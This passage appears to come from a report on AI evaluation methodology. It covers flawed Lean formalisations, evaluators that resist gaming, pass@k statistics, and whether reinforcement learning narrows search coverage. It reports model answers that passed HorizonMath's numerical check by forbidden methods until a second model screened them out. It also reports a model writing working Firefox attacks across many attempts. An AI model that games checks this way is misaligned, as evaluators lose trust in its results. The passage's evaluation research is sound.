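A proof checker such as Lean removes most of these problems, because it tests every step instead of a few examples. But it checks only the statement that somebody wrote down. Fermat's Last Theorem implies that no two positive cubes add up to a third cube. Here is a careless translation into Lean:

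```
theorem no_sum_of_cubes :
  ¬ ∃ a b c : ℕ, a ^ 3 + b ^ 3 = c ^ 3
```

In Lean, the natural numbers ℕ include 0, and 0³ + 1³ = 1³, so this statement is false. A system that tries to prove or disprove it would find a valid disproof almost immediately, but the disproof would have no bearing on the real theorem.

Other mistakes make a statement too easy to prove. If a theorem's assumptions contradict each other, anything follows from them. Lean's conventions can also surprise a mathematician. For natural numbers, Lean defines 3 − 5 as 0, and it defines division by zero as 0. A formula that relies on ordinary subtraction can therefore mean something different in Lean.

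When the problem statement is flawed, more samples or a second proof checker won't help, because every accepted proof is a valid answer to the wrong question. A flawed statement is often much easier to settle than the intended one, so the search is likely to settle it first. In this way, searches on several misread Erdős problems produced correct but irrelevant answers.

Automatic tests can catch some mistakes in the statement. Its author can prove in Lean that the assumptions hold for at least one example, or that the statement gives the right answer in simple cases. For the cubes, trying 0 and 1 would expose the mistake. Such tests catch only errors that somebody thought to look for, so an expert still has to read the statement. Reading it is usually far less work than reading the proof, though a statement can depend on a long chain of definitions.

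Many results are also too hard to formalise, such as Georgiev and colleagues' four-dimensional Kakeya construction. Even in three dimensions, they got a Lean proof only because Lean's mathematical library already contained everything the proof needed.

### Human review

NIST says that the scoring functions in AI evaluations must capture what the evaluator intends and resist gaming. People have to judge whether a function captures that intent, since a program can test only what somebody has written into it. Reviewers can also recognise a suspicious result before they know its cause. A score better than a proven limit must be wrong, and a hundredfold speedup over widely used software deserves checking.

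Reviewers can check only a small share of what a search produces, and they may overlook a plausible false positive. They are most useful when they examine the final candidates and the evaluator, fix any loopholes, and then run the search again.

A surprising score can also mean that the reviewers are wrong. In a problem about the roots of polynomials, Georgiev and colleagues thought they knew exactly which inequalities of a certain kind were true. They expected AlphaEvolve to find counterexamples to all the others, but it couldn't find any for some of them. When they studied its best polynomials, they realised they had overlooked one of the problem's conditions, that the roots must add up to zero. They then conjectured two stronger inequalities, which another mathematician later proved.

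## Estimating a model's capability from single attempts or from search

"Capability" can mean what a model does reliably, what it does on a typical attempt, or what people can get from it with search and an evaluator. These can differ enormously for the same model and task. If each independent attempt succeeds with probability p, then all of k attempts succeed with probability p^k, and at least one succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − p)^k. For ten attempts:

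| Success rate of one attempt | All ten succeed | At least one succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 90% | almost 100% |
| 50% | 0.1% | 99.9% |
| 1% | almost 0% | 9.6% |

If each attempt has an independent 50% chance of success, a model has about a 0.1% chance of succeeding ten times in a row, so it is unsuitable for a job that requires this. The same model has about a 99.9% chance of producing at least one correct answer in ten attempts, so it works very well for someone who can test the answers and keep a correct one.

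A company that wants a model to issue refunds without supervision needs to know how reliable it is. A programmer who asks once and reads the answer mostly needs to know how good a typical attempt is. Someone judging whether a model could discover a better algorithm, or help an attacker find a software flaw, needs to know what it can do with search, because researchers and attackers can try many times and test the results in private.

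*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis et al., 2026) measured models' reliability on questions that people find easy. One question asks how many of the mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. The 544 questions come in groups of four close variants. The best five of 18 models answered 96% to 98% of questions correctly on a single try, but averaged 86% when they had to be right consistently across repeated tries and related questions.

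Weaker models had much larger gaps. In a comparison of 12 models, the least consistent one scored 18.6% on the strict measure but at least 98.5% when only one of four tries had to succeed. A model can therefore have nearly perfect coverage and still be too unreliable to run unsupervised.

These scores probably exaggerate how often models fail ordinary easy questions, because Kelly and colleagues built the exam from questions that at least one of five models had answered incorrectly. Visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, and extra reasoning helped much less with perception than with text.

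### What repeated failure rules out

Suppose a model fails n independent attempts at a task. The highest success rate that is still plausible at 95% confidence is the one that would produce n straight failures 5% of the time:

$$(1-p)^n=0.05,\qquad\text{so}\qquad p=1-0.05^{1/n}\approx\frac{3}{n}.$$

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. The approximation works well once n is more than about 20.

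| Failures in a row | Highest plausible success rate |
|---|---|
| 1 | 95% |
| 3 | 63% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 100 | 2.95% |
| 1,000 | 0.30% |

After 100 failures, a success rate of almost 3% is still plausible. At that rate, at least one of 1,000 attempts would almost certainly succeed. Each batch of 100 has a 5% chance of failing completely, so the chance that all ten batches fail is 0.05^10, or about one in 10 trillion.

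This is an upper limit, and the true rate may well be zero, but a short test can't rule out success in a long search. Suppose a safety team wants 95% confidence that an attacker with 1,000 attempts has at most a 10% chance of success. The success rate per attempt must then be below about one in 9,500, and the team would need to see about 28,000 failures in a row.

Failures on different tasks give a tighter estimate of the average success rate than of the rate on any one task. GPT-6 Astra's 172 failed attempts on 56 Erdős problems suggest an average success rate below about 1.7%. But there were only about three attempts per problem, so the success rate on a single problem could still be as high as 63%.

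The calculation also applies only to further attempts with the same set-up. If a prompt leaves out something the model needs, another thousand attempts with it may fail for the same reason. AlphaEvolve found better Nikodym sets only after the researchers told it such sets were possible.

### Attempts and budgets in published tests

The HorizonMath benchmark checks answers automatically, so Wang and colleagues could have sampled many answers to each problem without more expert graders, but cost generally limited them to one attempt per problem. GPT-5.6 Sol Max failed once on each of 97 problems with no known solution, but one failure doesn't show that the model can't solve a problem. The researchers had rated the unsolved problems for difficulty from 1 to 3, reserving 3 for major breakthroughs, and none of the six that the model solved was rated 3.

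The number of tokens used in one attempt varies by model and by outcome. Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote an average of about 22,000 tokens per problem and Claude Opus 4.6 about 80,000. Failures also used more tokens than successes. Sol Max used about 40,000 tokens on a wrong answer and 18,000 on a right one. Its single pass through the benchmark took about 4.2 million tokens, so 100 attempts per problem would take roughly 420 million.

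In tests of dangerous capabilities, the number of attempts can decide the result. In Anthropic's Firefox experiment, Claude Opus 4.6 produced two working attacks in several hundred attempts. If the true rate was two in 300, a test with ten attempts would have produced no working attacks about 93% of the time, and a reader might have concluded that the model couldn't write them.

Spending limits also affect scores. One of GPT-6 Astra's solutions to an Erdős problem was too expensive to count towards its benchmark score. A reported failure is therefore hard to interpret unless the report gives the number of attempts, the budget for each, the scaffold, any hints, and the rule for recognising success.

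### Predicting success from a small sample

Evaluators often can't make as many attempts as users or attackers will, so researchers have tried to predict success rates at large budgets from small ones. The simplest way is to extend the coverage curve, but this can be very inaccurate. Suppose a model solves 60% of a benchmark's problems once in 20 attempts on average, and the rest once in 100,000. Coverage would be 24% with ten samples per problem, 60% with 100, and 64% with 10,000. Assuming that coverage grows by the same factor from 100 to 1,000 samples as it did from ten to 100 would predict an impossible 148% with 1,000.

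Kazdan, Sullivan and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models*, found that such extrapolations often predicted coverage above 100% on real data. They note that an ordinary line fit wrongly treats the points on a coverage curve as independent, although they all come from the same samples.

A better approach is to estimate how success rates vary between problems. Schaeffer and colleagues did this by sorting the observed rates into bins and fitting a curve to them. On artificial data, their estimate of how fast coverage improves had about a tenth the error of a line fit. But Kazdan and colleagues found that on real data this method consistently underestimated success at large budgets.

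They instead fitted the counts of successes and failures directly, assuming that success rates follow a beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1. With shape parameters α and β, the predicted coverage is

$$1-\frac{B(\alpha,\beta+k)}{B(\alpha,\beta)},$$

where B is a standard function called the beta function. If α and β are both 1, every success rate is equally likely and the formula becomes 1 − 1/(k + 1), which gives 50% for one attempt and 99% for 99. A smaller α puts more problems near zero, so coverage rises more slowly.

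They also changed how they allocated samples across problems. Their method always samples next from the problem with the fewest successes so far, and breaks ties in favour of the one with the fewest attempts, because further samples from an easy problem would add almost no information about coverage at large k.

In one comparison, where the methods had 10,000 samples in total, about 1% of the full data, the new method came closest to the true coverage. In an artificial test, the researchers used an average of four samples per problem to predict coverage at 1,000 attempts. The typical error was about 17 percentage points with Schaeffer and colleagues' method, 0.4 with the new one, and 0.25 when it also chose which problems to sample. But this test was unusually favourable, because its success rates followed a beta distribution, as the method assumes.

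Real benchmarks may contain problems that a model can never solve. A beta distribution can't represent these, so it predicts that coverage will eventually approach 100% on every benchmark. Kazdan and colleagues also couldn't check predictions about success rates below one in 10,000, and they say that AI companies may need predictions for budgets several orders of magnitude larger than theirs. Their method assumes that a problem's success rate stays the same from one attempt to the next, so it can't predict the results of FunSearch, AlphaEvolve or any agent that learns from its failures.

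A related problem is predicting rare behaviour across millions of different requests, rather than repeated attempts at one. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) scores each test request by how likely it is to produce the behaviour, fits a line to the ten highest scores, and extends that line to larger numbers of requests. The highest scores are the most relevant data, but a different set of test requests could change the forecast considerably.

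### Does reinforcement learning narrow the search?

Reinforcement learning that rewards a model for answers that pass an automatic check can improve the model's single attempts. In 2025 researchers began to dispute whether it can also make the model worse for search. In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested models before and after such training, using mathematics, programming and questions about images. The trained versions did better with one attempt, but with tens or hundreds of attempts, the original models, known as base models, caught up and then overtook them. On Minerva, a set of mathematics and science problems, a 32-billion-parameter base model was about nine percentage points ahead at 128 attempts.

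A made-up example with two problems shows how this can happen:

| | Problem A | Problem B | pass@1 | pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 10% | 2% | 6% | 99.7% |
| After training | 90% | 0% | 45% | 50% |

Training makes the model much better at the problem it already solved fairly often, and the model stops finding the rarer solution to the other problem. This is a big improvement for a user who makes one attempt, but it halves the number of problems solved by a search with 256 attempts and a good evaluator.

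Yue and colleagues concluded that the training had taught the models no fundamentally new reasoning. On one competition, the base model solved nearly all the problems that the trained model solved. The base model also assigned high probabilities to the trained model's answers, although this comparison covered only two problems, with 16 answers per model for each problem. By contrast, distillation, which trains a smaller model on a stronger model's worked solutions, raised the smaller model's coverage at every number of attempts. Distillation can evidently supply methods that the smaller model lacked.

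One reply is that the base models were guessing. Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, counted a sample only if another model judged its reasoning correct as well as its answer. By this measure, the trained model stayed ahead of the base model at every budget up to 1,024 attempts on the 2024 and 2025 editions of AIME, an American school mathematics competition. It showed no improvement on Minerva, perhaps because its training problems all had whole-number answers, while Minerva has many physics problems and less restricted answer formats.

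Guessing is a serious concern on AIME, where every answer is a whole number from 0 to 999. A set of 1,024 blind guesses has a 64% chance of including the correct answer.

Wen and colleagues also explain why rewarding correct answers can improve reasoning. Let α be the chance of a right answer when the reasoning is sound, β the chance when it isn't, and c the share of samples with sound reasoning. The average reward is cα + (1 − c)β, so sound samples beat the average by

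$$(1-c)(\alpha-\beta),$$

and unsound ones fall short of it by c(α − β). As long as sound reasoning leads to right answers more often, training favours it. This applies to the average, however. A model's reasoning can become sounder overall even as it loses a rare method that solved a few hard problems.

Lucky guesses can't explain everything that Yue and colleagues found. They saw the same pattern in programming, where passing all the tests by luck is almost impossible. They also read solutions to AIME problems that the base model solved less than 5% of the time. Of the six problems they could judge clearly, five had at least one sound solution. Six is a small sample, but they read the solutions themselves, while Wen and colleagues relied mainly on a model to judge reasoning. Taşaltı and colleagues have since shown that such judges often miss errors.

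Another explanation is that training continues too long on problems the model can already solve. Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, note that training usually draws about eight samples per problem. If one of the eight is right, the model probably solves that problem often enough that 256 attempts would almost certainly include a success. Further training on that problem can improve pass@1 but not pass@256.

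Researchers trained a 7-billion-parameter model for 20 passes over the same set of about 7,500 problems. Between the fifth pass and the last, its average pass@1 on two harder benchmarks rose only from 37.3% to 37.7%, while pass@256 fell from 75.2% to 70.6%. The model became able to solve some problems that the base model had failed in all 256 attempts, but it lost the ability to solve a larger number. When the researchers trained only on problems with no successes among the eight samples, pass@256 rose above the base model's on both benchmarks.

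A method built on this idea matched or beat the base model's pass@256 on all four benchmarks tested. The largest gain was on AIME 2025, from 53.3% to 63.3%, but that is only three more problems solved (19 of 30 instead of 16). The evaluation checked only final answers, so a few of these successes could be lucky guesses.

*MATH-Beyond* (2025) tests directly for new abilities, using problems that a base model failed to solve in 1,024 attempts. Three models trained with reinforcement learning from the same 1.5-billion-parameter base solved fewer than 10% of them. Even this may overstate what they learned. After 1,024 failures, a success rate of 0.3% is still plausible, and at that rate the base model would probably solve the problem at least once in another 1,024 attempts, without any training. Repeating the 1,024 attempts with the base model would show how much of the gain was chance.

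*Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) reports higher pass@1 and pass@256 for several model families. In its method, a teacher guides the model on problems near or beyond the model's limit, and reinforcement learning then consolidates what the model has learned. The new ways of solving problems may therefore come from the teacher, which would fit Yue and colleagues' finding about distillation.

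The evidence on longer training is mixed. Wen and colleagues cite ProRL, which found new patterns of reasoning after prolonged training but also some loss of coverage, and AceReason-Nemotron, which reported gains at up to 1,024 attempts. ProRL suggested that earlier experiments had covered too few subjects and stopped too soon. Chen, Zheng and colleagues found that their model got worse with longer training, but they had reused the same problems throughout, so variety in the problems may matter more than the amount of training.

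Earlier versions of AlphaProof could not match the final one even with vastly more search, which makes it a strong counterexample to the general claim that reinforcement learning only makes existing solutions more likely. The decline in coverage looks like a real weakness of common training methods on small and medium-sized models rather than an inherent limit of reinforcement learning. Still, the model with the best pass@1 may not be the best choice for a large search, so it is useful to test candidate models with many attempts.

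### When single attempts are the better measure

Search helps little where there is no good evaluator. Someone who asks for medical advice, for example, can't run 1,000 answers through a test.

Even mathematical answers can need more than a numerical check. HorizonMath problems often require an exact formula, but a program can match the right number by computing it numerically instead. A second model screens the answers for forbidden methods. It rejected 50 answers from GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's Codex software and 43 from GPT-5.4 Pro, all of which had passed the numerical check. Wang and colleagues say the benchmark would significantly overstate what the models can do without this screening.

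Failures can also be expensive. If an agent succeeds once in 100 attempts and each failure costs $50 to clean up, each success costs almost $5,000 in cleanup, plus the cost of computing. Some failures, such as a payment to the wrong account, may be impossible to undo. Attackers face a similar problem when they can't test an attack in private, because a failed attempt may alert the target.

A search result also depends on the rest of the system. Codey completed FunSearch's 3,003-string set only with the human-written skeleton, so that result doesn't measure Codey alone. The prompt, tools and token limit still affect single attempts, but there are fewer outside factors to account for, so models are easier to compare.
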